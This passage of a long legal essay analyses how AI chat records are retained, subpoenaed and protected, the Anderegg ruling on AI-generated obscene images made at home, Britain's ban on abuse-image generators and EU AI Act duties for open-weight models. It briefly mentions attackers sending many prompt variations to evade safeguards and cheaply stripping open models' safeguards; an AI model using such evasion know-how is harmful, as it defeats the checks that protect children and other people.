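Courts disagree more openly about *work product*, a separate protection for material prepared for litigation. Rakoff limited it to material that lawyers or their agents prepare, or that reveals the lawyers' strategy. He declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge of the same court had protected a litigant's own preparations without requiring that a lawyer direct them. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, a court in Michigan also protected the work that a woman representing herself had done with ChatGPT. The federal bar association NDNY-FCBA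 dates that decision to a week before Rakoff's.

The rulings in *Warner* and *Heppner* are compatible, because a person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's work herself, and work-product protection under the civil rules expressly covers documents that a party prepares. Telling almost any outsider about a privileged conversation can end the privilege, but sharing work product usually ends its protection only if an opponent is likely to obtain it. A host's privacy policy should therefore matter less to a work-product claim than to a privilege claim.

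### How long hosts keep conversations

A court can obtain only what somebody has kept. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* set out the retention rules for personal accounts, and ConductAtlas summarises those for Google's Gemini app. OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* give the retention periods for businesses that use the API.

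| Service | Normal retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons, or if already de-identified |
| Claude, personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years; de-identified training data up to 5 years if the user allows training |
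| Gemini app | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months | Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years, even after deletion |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal reasons or to prevent harm; zero retention for approved customers |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years; zero retention by agreement, with limits for the newest models |

The conversations that interest the police most are often the ones a host keeps longest. If Anthropic's software flags a chat as breaking the company's rules, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the software's scores for seven. This also applies to chats flagged by mistake, so the company may keep a novelist's violent scene for much longer than 30 days, even if the novelist deletes it.

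Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. It can also, with written notice, end zero retention for a particular customer's use of a particular model if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read that customer's flagged content. People with ordinary ChatGPT accounts cannot get zero retention.

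In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work, and a system that doesn't retain requests cannot detect the pattern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the change to be unpopular with customers. By November Anthropic had partly reversed it. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can use Fable with zero retention for a limited time, until they can move to a system that may store the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control.

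OpenAI announced a similar system in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer stores its own conversations, automated software looks for patterns across them, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. A subpoena to OpenAI would produce very little, but an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the text stored on the customer's own servers. A business whose conversations no one kept before might now have to search them.

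### How the state reaches a host's records

American investigators mostly use the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, which requires stronger justification for more revealing information. They can get basic account details, such as a name, payment information, login times and internet addresses, with a subpoena, which a prosecutor can usually issue without asking a judge. They need a court order for other account records, such as detailed logs of when someone used the account, and must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation. They normally get a warrant for the conversations themselves, which requires a judge to find *probable cause*, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Act's text allows them to obtain some stored content without a warrant, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that emails require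 one, and large providers generally insist on one.

Investigators can also tell a host to preserve an account for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they prepare the paperwork. Someone who deletes a chat during that time may not know that the host has kept a copy, and a judge can forbid the host to tell the user.

Whether the Constitution itself requires a warrant depends on the *third-party doctrine*. In two decisions from the 1970s, about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect information people voluntarily give to a company. If that rule applied to chatbots, Congress could let the police read users' conversations without a warrant.

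The U.S. Supreme Court has been narrowing the doctrine. In 2018 it refused to apply it to a week of phone location records, and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that refusal to two hours of more precise location data held by Google. Justice Kagan wrote in the opinion that the data revealed far more about a person than a list of phone numbers does, and that the user had not really "shared" it, because nobody turns on a phone's services to show a company his movements. She compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

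Chats are not on her list, but they resemble emails and private journals much more than cancelled cheques. The government could reply that chatbot users send their words to the company so that its computers will use them, but so do people who ask a map app for directions, and Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Lower courts will probably require a warrant for chats, though they do not have to, because the holding concerned only location data. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, complained that the majority had left it unclear how much of the third-party doctrine survives.

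*Chatrie* would not have helped the people in the other two cases. The publishers are private parties, and the FBI had a warrant for Heppner's home. His lawyers did not dispute the warrant's validity.

Central storage also lets police search many people's records to find a suspect, as they did in *Chatrie*. Police investigating a bank robbery had no suspect, so they got a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to search its records for every phone near the bank at the time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police could try the same thing with a chatbot host, seeking the identity of everyone who had asked how to disable a certain alarm. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid, so the limits on such searches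 remain uncertain.

In July 2025 Google moved this location data from its servers to users' own devices, and told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The change is a useful comparison for self-hosting. The records still exist on a very large number of phones, but the police now have to identify whose phone they want before they can search it.

### How the state reaches a home computer

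Police ordinarily need a warrant to search a computer at home, and the warrant must describe the place and the things they are looking for. They then take the machine or copy its disk, and search the copy later. Since 2014 they have also needed a warrant to search a phone they take from someone during an arrest. They can search without a warrant if the owner or someone who shares the computer consents.

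A search warrant requires probable cause whether the chats are on a home computer or a host's server, but the owner of a home computer usually learns of the search at once because officers come to the door. He may also have encrypted the disk, whereas a host that can read its users' chats can hand them over in readable form. American courts disagree about when the right against self-incrimination lets a suspect refuse to unlock a device. The man who runs Gemma on a rented server has less protection than he would at home, because police can serve a warrant on the cloud company and have it copy his disk without his knowledge.

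### The same disputes with a local model

If ChatGPT's users had instead run an open-weight model on their own laptops, OpenAI would have had no conversations to preserve or hand over. The publishers could still have downloaded the model and tested whether it recites their articles. But to learn how often real people used it that way, they would have had to find individual users and subpoena each one, which would be far too expensive for a sample of any size. Local use is therefore very good protection against this kind of disclosure for people who have no part in a lawsuit.

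Self-hosting protects a party to the lawsuit much less. Under the federal rules, a party must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", including chats saved on a laptop. If the publishers sued a company that ran a model on its own servers, that company would have the same duties as OpenAI, though with fewer logs. It would have to stop deleting relevant logs as soon as it could reasonably expect the lawsuit, even if it had promised its employees to erase them.

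If Heppner had used a local model, the FBI would still have arrived with the same warrant and found the same reports. But Anthropic would have had no copy and no account records, and Rakoff would have had no privacy policy to cite. Heppner could then have argued that his reports were like the private notes a client writes for a meeting with his lawyer, which courts sometimes protect. Rakoff rejected that comparison specifically because Heppner had first shared the contents with a third party. Typing his lawyers' advice into a local model also would not have disclosed it to anyone.

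A local model would have given Heppner a better argument about confidentiality, but he might still have failed to keep the documents from the prosecutors. A local model, like Claude, is not a lawyer, and his lawyers had not asked him to use one. Under Rakoff's view of work product, the reports would still be unprotected, while the reasoning in *Shih* would probably protect them whether the model was local or hosted.

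He could have set the software to save no history, but any report he exported would still be on the disk. Deleted files can survive in backups, and sometimes on the disk until the computer reuses the space. If the chat folder synchronises with an online storage service, another host has a copy. Even if no text remains, the model's files and their dates may show that someone used it, and a lawyer in a civil case can question the user under oath about what he typed.

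The timing of a deletion also matters. Someone who turned off chat history years before any dispute has usually broken no rule and has nothing to produce, like a business with a zero-retention contract. Heppner already had a grand jury subpoena when he wrote his reports, so destroying them could have been obstruction of justice. In a civil case, if a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent, the judge may tell the jury to presume it was unfavourable to that party.

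A host can also help its users by contesting legal demands for their data. OpenAI fought the publishers' demands for months, though it had its own reasons to. In *Chatrie*, as Justice Jackson noted, the police at first wanted further data on all 19 phones and settled for nine only because Google objected. Someone who keeps his chats at home has to find and pay for a lawyer himself.

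## The Anderegg appeal: what a person makes with a model at home

Police with a warrant can search a home computer, but the First Amendment limits when prosecutors can charge its owner for what is stored on it. In *United States v. Anderegg*, decided on 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied that limit to the output of a local model. Prosecutors had accused a man of using one to make obscene images of children on his laptop. The court held that they could not prosecute him merely for having the images at home, but he still faces trial for making and sending them.

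### How Meta's report led police to the laptop

Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, installed Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and added components that widened what it could depict. Stable Diffusion is a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Because he ran it himself, no hosting company saw his prompts or the results.

Anderegg came to the authorities' attention because he allegedly sent some of the images to a minor in an Instagram direct message. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, recounts that Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the message to NCMEC's CyberTipline in October 2023, under the same reporting statute that applied to Dropbox. The sender had also told the minor how he made the images with Stable Diffusion. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home with a warrant. They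 found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, according to The Independent, and prosecutors say many were child sexual abuse material.

Meta reported Anderegg, but it hosted the messaging service he used, not the model. If he had never sent anything, Meta would have had nothing to report. A duty to monitor local models would be meant to find people who make such images and never send them, and one case cannot show how many of them there are. But the existing law did work when a real child became involved.

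### The four counts

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, possessing at least one, and transferring obscene material to a person under 16. In 2025 Judge Peterson of the federal trial court dismissed the possession count and left the other three in place. The government appealed.

Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg* notes that Anderegg had also asked Peterson to dismiss the production count, arguing that he had a right to make obscene material privately as well as to keep it. Peterson refused. A defendant ordinarily cannot appeal such a refusal until after a conviction, so the Seventh Circuit considered only possession.

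### What the government may forbid at home

*Obscenity* is a narrow legal category. Under a 1973 Supreme Court test, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex, if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so the government can punish people for selling or sending it.

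In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court made an exception for the home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state has no business telling a man alone in his house "what books he may read or what films he may watch". Georgia had argued that it could protect his mind from the effects of obscenity, but the Court rejected that argument with little consideration.

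A separate rule applies to sexual images of real children. The Court decided in 1982 that they have no First Amendment protection even when they are not obscene, because producing them involves the abuse of a child and circulating them adds to the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed states to punish people for keeping such images at home. The Court thought Ohio's aim of protecting the children by destroying the market for the images was a much better reason than Georgia's concern for the viewer's mind.

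In 1996 Congress went further and banned images that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down this ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered virtual images, whose production has no victim, even when they were not obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with the statute used against Anderegg. It covers only obscene images, but the minor shown need not exist.

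The possession charge fell between these decisions, as the table shows.

| What a person keeps at home | Can the government punish it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene material involving adults | No | *Stanley* |
| Sexual images of real children, obscene or not | Yes | *Osborne* |
| Virtual images of children that are not obscene | No | *Free Speech Coalition* |
| Virtual images of children that are obscene | No, in the Seventh Circuit | *Anderegg* |

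### The government's arguments

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the case against Anderegg involved interstate commerce. His computer had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. In the full opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Lee replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Congress includes this element in criminal statutes mainly to establish a basis for federal power, and it has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. The government had also conceded at the hearing that it would rely only on possession in the home.

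This part of the ruling matters to anyone who runs a local model, since nearly all of them downloaded it. If downloading something removed the protection of *Stanley*, little digital material would be protected. But Lee accepted that the government can regulate the download itself. The Supreme Court has held several times that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to import it, carry it across state lines or have someone supply it.

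The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material involving adults. Lee found no basis for this, because the reasoning in *Stanley* depended on where the man kept the films, not on what they showed.

That left the question of whether the government had reasons strong enough to override the right, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. It offered four, and the Supreme Court had considered each of them in 2002:

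- Offenders may use virtual images to groom children. The Court had answered that the government cannot ban material for adults because someone might misuse it with a child.
- The images may make abuse seem normal to the people who view them. The Court had wanted a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to actual abuse.
- A ban would shrink the market for images of real children. The Court had thought the opposite more likely, since few producers would risk prison for abusing a child if a computer could supply the same demand.
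- Prosecutors increasingly cannot prove that an image shows a real child. The Court had answered that the government cannot suppress lawful speech because it resembles unlawful speech.

Rejecting the grooming argument does not excuse the defendant for allegedly sending images to a minor, because prosecutors have charged that act separately and the charge survives. The Court had left room for better evidence of a link to abuse, but Lee found that the government had mostly repeated its old brief. He looked at some research himself and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 study, the federal sentencing commission found that 43.9% of possession offenders had also engaged in aggravating conduct, before or alongside the offence. This figure covers only people the authorities caught, and it cannot show that the images caused the conduct. An earlier commission report concluded that most research did not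 find that viewing such material causes sex offences without other risk factors.

The government drew one distinction that deserved a longer answer. The 1996 law reached material that people could lawfully make and sell, and the Court's remark about suppressing lawful speech plainly assumed this. Obscene images are unlawful almost everywhere outside the home, so it is less obvious that the remark protects them. Lee answered only that the Court had already rejected the government's justifications. A fuller answer might be that *Stanley* makes possession at home lawful, which puts the government in the same position as in 2002, but another court could reasonably disagree.

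### The concurrence and a further appeal

Lee wrote that the court had "some misgivings" but had to follow the Supreme Court's decisions until the justices changed them. He also wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion that agrees with the result, to ask the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. Judge Kolar joined it.

The concurrence points out that two justices foresaw the problem in 2002. Justice O'Connor expected computer images to become good enough to obstruct prosecutions over real ones. Justice Thomas thought that if this happened, the government might be allowed to restrict some narrow category of lawful images to enforce the law against unlawful ones. Lee noted that some experts think this has now happened, since offenders can make a real photograph look computer-generated and investigators may spend time searching for children who do not exist.

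He also raised an argument that the government had not made, that demand for generated images might create demand for real ones to train on. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image models. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a statement from a child-protection group, makes a similar point about models that learn from existing images. The argument seems weak against someone who downloads a general model, because its training is finished and using it requires no more images, but it is much stronger against someone who trains a customised version on abuse material. Lee thought the record in this case was too thin to decide the matter.

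The legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the justices to clarify the law. The government ordinarily had 90 days, until 23 November, to petition the Supreme Court, although an extension or a request for rehearing would have moved that date. Press reports and legal commentary up to 5 December mentioned neither a petition nor a rehearing request.

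### How little the ruling protects

The decision covers only wholly virtual images. The government conceded that it could not link Anderegg's images to any actual child. Altering an ordinary photograph of a real child to make it sexual affects that child's interests, and in 2002 the Supreme Court expressly left the ban on such images alone. A model customised to reproduce a particular child's likeness would raise the same issue.

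The decision also depends on the conduct taking place at home. It is unclear whether *Anderegg* would cover a man who self-hosted in the cloud, running the same model on a rented server and leaving the images there. He might argue that the server is effectively his own. But the cases that narrowed *Stanley* concerned material in transit, and he would have sent his files over the internet to a data centre.

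Other federal appeals courts need not follow the Seventh Circuit. The Eighth Circuit dealt with the same 2003 statute in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), after officers found three sexually explicit anime images on Seaton's computer. In March 2026, his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). Seaton was charged with possession with intent to distribute, so the two decisions do not directly conflict.

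Production is probably the most important limit for people who use generative models. In 1969 someone who had an obscene film at home had usually got it from somebody else, so the law could punish the seller and leave the viewer alone. Someone who generates an image both makes and views it, and the file on his laptop is evidence of both. If making the image at home is still a crime, prosecutors can charge him with that instead of possession, and the right to keep the image will protect hardly anyone who made it himself.

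Anderegg can raise this again if a jury convicts him. It would be odd if a man could keep an obscene drawing at home but go to prison for drawing it there, especially since *Stanley* was about keeping the government out of people's private thoughts. But the Supreme Court has repeatedly called *Stanley* a narrow decision and refused to extend it even to a traveller who brings obscene material home for his own use. A court that took the same approach would probably uphold the production count.

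### Text from a local language model

The 2003 statute covers only visual depictions. Text can still be obscene, and in 2008 the Fourth Circuit upheld convictions that were partly for obscene emails without pictures. But *Stanley* mentions books before films, so an obscene story kept on a laptop should have at least as much protection as an image. Prosecutors also have little interest in such cases. *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026) examined obscenity prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and found that federal authorities now use these laws mainly to add charges in child pornography cases.

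Most of what people write to a language model is not obscene, so its protection does not depend on *Stanley*. The First Amendment would protect the man's account of the quarrel with his brother even if he read it aloud in the street. His last sentence might be a threat, but writing it on a disconnected laptop is not a crime, because the law on threats punishes people for communicating them to somebody. If he then bought a gun and drove to his brother's house, prosecutors could use the conversation as evidence of what he intended. *Stanley* would not prevent this, because the crime would be the attempt, not the text.

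Instructions for a serious weapon are a harder case. In a footnote, the *Stanley* Court declined to decide whether the government could forbid people to possess other kinds of recorded material, such as information that could be used to injure the United States, and said there might be "compelling reasons" for such a law. The government would rely on that footnote to justify punishing people for keeping a model's instructions for making a pathogen, and its argument about the danger would be much more direct than the one that failed in *Anderegg*. But it would still have to show that the particular text was dangerous, not just that a local model can produce such instructions.

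Whether a model's output counts as speech is also somewhat uncertain. Coleman (2026), in slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, argued that the First Amendment protects both AI outputs and the people who prompt a model. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway was not ready to accept that the outputs are protected. The Seventh Circuit applied *Stanley* to machine-made images without discussing whether they were speech, perhaps because the right in *Stanley* belongs to the person who reads or watches. This makes the user's claim somewhat easier to make than a company's claim that its chatbot is speaking.

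### If a law made local software watch its user

Congress could in theory require every application that runs a local model to scan prompts and answers and report suspicious ones to the police. *Anderegg* does not decide whether such a law would be valid, because the case concerned what the government may punish, not how it may investigate. The most direct objection would rest on the Fourth Amendment, because the software would be searching as the state's agent, as Blocker alleged Dropbox did. Blocker lost because of the terms of service, but such terms would hardly help the government here, since some free software has no company behind it for the user to contract with.

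*Stanley* would strengthen the objection. The Court described freedom from unwanted government intrusion into a person's privacy as fundamental, and a program that reads everything a person types intrudes much more than a law against owning a film. The program would also have trouble identifying crimes. In the Seventh Circuit, if it flagged an obscene virtual image, the owner would have a right to keep that image, though the image might also be evidence that he had made it illegally. And if experts can no longer tell a virtual image from a real one, the program probably cannot either.

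A narrower law would be easier to defend. Congress might require software to compare files only with the hashes of known abuse images of real children. *Osborne* allows the government to ban those images even at home, so *Stanley* would not block the law, but the Fourth Amendment problem would remain. Congress might instead require developers to train models to refuse requests for obscene images of children. That duty would fall on suppliers, whom *Stanley* does not protect, but the law would still face a free-speech challenge if it also made models refuse requests for lawful material.

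### The British ban on a kind of model

The defence that succeeded for Anderegg in Wisconsin would not have been available in the United Kingdom, where it is already a crime to make, possess or distribute AI-generated abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, also bans some of the models that produce them.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence for England and Wales, and the government says it will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland. It is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which means a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the section covers a file of weights on a laptop as well as a website. The maximum sentence is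 five years. The government's legislation website still listed the offence as not in force on 28 July 2026.

The ban depends on what someone made or adapted a model for, not on what it can do, so it should exclude general models, as ministers intended. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images, for instance by training them on such images or on a particular child's likeness, and will not criminalise AI developers. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a webpage with links to models of 128 named victims. Banning such models protects real children, so the case for banning them does not depend on the disputed claim that virtual images lead to abuse.

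Some cases will be less clear because users combine models with components that other people have written, and a component made for adult images may also make abuse images possible. On facts like Anderegg's, British prosecutors would have to prove that he had adapted the model for abuse images, although what he did with it would be good evidence. Someone who downloads a modified model without knowing its history has a defence if he proves that he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. The definition covers only images, so it excludes a language model that writes abusive stories. The word "facilitating" might cover a language model adapted to write prompts for an image generator.

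The law does not require anyone to monitor private computers. An internet company that stores a banned model for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly when it finds out. Police would mostly discover a model on a home computer as they found Anderegg's images, by searching the machine after a tip about something else. The Act also lets border officers who have reasonable suspicion make travellers unlock their devices, but their scan compares files with a database of known images, so it would miss a newly generated image and presumably the model that made it.

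A careful offender who never shares anything may therefore escape notice, as he would under the current law. Parliament was more cautious about possession in a related case. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended* says the Act creates a separate offence of making, adapting or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images, but the offence does not cover merely possessing the tools.

An American version of the British offence would face a challenge under *Stanley* if it punished people for keeping a model at home. The government could argue that a model is a tool rather than something a person reads or watches, and *Stanley* expressly left the government free to ban possession of things like drugs and guns. The government could also argue that a model trained on images of abused children continues their exploitation, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. The owner would reply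 that the weights are information and that the government is banning them because of the images they can produce. His argument would be weaker against a law that banned only the supply of such models, because *Stanley* gives him no right to receive one from somebody else.

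## European law: one open-weight model and four operators

The European Union also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse images, and has done so since 2 December 2026. Unlike the British offence, the ban does not apply to a person who uses such a system privately at home, because it is part of the AI Act, which places its duties on people who supply AI systems or use them professionally. Criminal laws still apply to the images.

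Three other European laws sort people differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the handling of information about identifiable people. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers companies that carry or store information for their users, and the new Product Liability Directive covers those who supply defective products. To compare the four laws, take one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, and suppose that four operators in the EU run the same unmodified file:

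- A man runs it on his laptop and asks about the quarrel with his brother.
- A clinic runs it on its own server, where staff use it to draft letters and summarise patients' notes.
- A start-up runs it as a public chatbot under its own brand and saves users' chat histories.
- A cloud company runs it and sells access to other businesses, whose software sends it prompts.

### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

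Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a *provider* is someone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, whether or not they charge. A *deployer* is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for "a personal non-professional activity".

The Act also distinguishes models from systems. The German law firm GvW explains in *What you need to know when self-hosting LLMs* (2025) that a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Google is therefore the provider of Gemma, and whoever builds a chat application around Gemma is the provider of that application.

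The man at home has no duties as long as his use is purely personal. If he were a freelance translator and used the same laptop for a client's contract, he would be a deployer, though the Act demands very little of a deployer who only translates contracts. The exclusion depends on what he uses the model for, not on where it runs, so it would also cover him if he used ChatGPT. The position of the company behind his local software is less certain. If an application and the model it loads together form an AI system, the company may be a provider even though it never sees a prompt. But it could argue that the user chose the model and assembled the system himself.

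The clinic is a deployer. It may also be a provider if it writes its own interface, because the Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service. Being a provider as well makes little difference for ordinary office work. The clinic must support its staff in learning about AI, a duty that lawmakers softened in July, but it has no duty to read what they type.

The start-up is clearly a provider, because it offers a system to the public under its own name. Its main duties come from Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and mark generated text so that software can detect it. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the marking. The start-up would have the same duties if it used a closed model on somebody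 else's servers, because it would still be offering the chatbot under its own name.

The cloud company has few duties. Google put the model on the market first, and the Act defines a *distributor* as someone who makes an AI *system* available, which leaves out a company that sells access to somebody else's unmodified model. The cloud company must still agree in writing on technical help with any customer that builds the model into a high-risk system. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free open-source tools from this duty, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If the cloud company adds a chat page under its own brand, it becomes a provider like the start-up.

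Who supervises a chatbot also depends on who made its model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the European Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would supervise a chatbot that Google built on Gemma, while a national authority would normally supervise the start-up's. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain any data it considers necessary to check compliance, which might include conversations.

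### What an open-source licence changes

The AI Act has two exemptions for open source, and neither helps the four operators much. The first, in Article 2(12), covers AI *systems* released under free and open-source licences. It does not apply to systems that are high-risk, banned by the Act, or covered by Article 50. Article 50 covers chatbots, so the start-up would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine even if it published all its code.

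The second exemption covers the developers of *models*. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that if a model has a free and open-source licence and does not pose a *systemic risk*, its developers need not write technical documentation or give it to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

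Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. Users must be free to run, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must not make money from access to it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption if it charges commercial users, even if access is free for everyone else, or if it collects personal data from people who download the model, unless it needs the data purely for security. GvW notes that licences vary widely, from permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 to Meta's licence for Llama, which restricts how people may use the model and requires them to delete it if the agreement ends. Meta could not delete a copy from a disconnected laptop, but it could sue a user who kept one.

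If Gemma qualifies, Google benefits, but the start-up may be slightly worse off because it loses the right to documentation that a closed-model developer would have to provide. If a more powerful open model poses a systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce that risk, but a clinic that downloads the model takes on none of those duties. The Act addresses the dangers of a very capable open model before release, and its rules for such models depend little on who runs them afterwards.

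### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The clinic might want to *fine-tune* Gemma, which means training it further on examples of its own letters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token of text. Assume that Google trained Gemma on 15 trillion tokens and that the clinic has 100 million tokens of letters:

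Original training: 6 × 31 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

One third of that: ≈ 9.3 × 10²³ operations

The clinic's fine-tuning: 6 × 31 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

The clinic would have to do 50,000 times as much training to become a model provider. If nobody outside Google knows the original figure, the threshold for a model without systemic risk falls to a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 1,800 times the clinic's training. Connecting the model to a searchable library of medical guidelines doesn't count as training because, as GvW notes, this doesn't change the weights.

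The threshold depends on how much computation a modification uses, regardless of how dangerous the result is. Removing an open model's safeguards takes very little computation, so a person who does that and publishes the result would usually not be a model provider either. If the publisher is a hobbyist, the Act may not cover the release at all, because releasing a model counts as placing it on the market only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity".

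However, the clinic can become the provider of a *high-risk* system without changing any parameters. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists three ways a company can become such a provider under Article 25: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a new purpose that is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sorting emergency patients by urgency as a high-risk purpose. If the clinic told its nurses to use the letter-drafting assistant for this, it would take over a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complies. The assistant's original supplier would have to help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

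These high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for purposes listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system that suggests diagnoses could fall into the later group, but European device law has lighter rules for some software that hospitals make for themselves, and it is not entirely clear how these rules fit with the AI Act. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

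### Logs and incident reports

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 requires a deployer to "monitor the operation" of its system. The deployer must check whether the system works properly, but Article 26 does not require it to monitor users. For example, a nurse who notices that the triage assistant keeps underrating chest pain is doing the monitoring that Article 26 requires.

The deployer must also keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers have a similar duty for the logs they control. A clinic with its own server probably controls all the logs, while one that uses a hosted system may control only some, so self-hosting can leave an organisation with more records to keep. The logs are meant to record events that help people trace faults and risks, so they need not contain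 every prompt in full.

Incident reports are mainly the provider's responsibility. Under *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, reproduced by Springlex, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the national market authority once it finds a probable link between its system and a serious incident, and within 15 days of learning of the incident at the latest. A death or serious harm to someone's health counts, even if the system caused it only indirectly. A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider first. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance makes the deployer responsible for the report if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. A clinic that downloaded a system from a volunteer project could easily become responsible this way.

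An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk, so if one of the start-up's users attacked his brother, Article 73 would not require a report. Even where it applies, the report goes to a product regulator after the harm, not to the police as a warning. The developers of the most powerful models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's voluntary code of practice for meeting this duty, developers track relevant information throughout the model's life, report incidents "without undue delay" and take corrective action. A developer that hosts its own model can check its records, but one that only publishes weights would have to rely mostly on news reports, researchers and complaints.

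### The ban on abuse-image generators

The AI Act comes closest to treating hosts differently in its ban on systems that generate abuse images or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not supply a system intended for either purpose. Nor may it supply a general system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

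The preamble to the amendments lists examples of safeguards. Some work inside the model, such as removing bad data before training and teaching the model to refuse. Others, such as prompt filters and abuse detection systems, need somebody to run them. A provider that keeps "effective control", for instance through a website, might also follow up and report cases of misuse, in line with privacy law. When users get round the safeguards, the corrections a provider has to make depend on how it released the system, and the preamble specifically mentions open-source releases. A publisher of weights therefore has to do most of its work before release, while a host can be expected to keep dealing with misuse afterwards.

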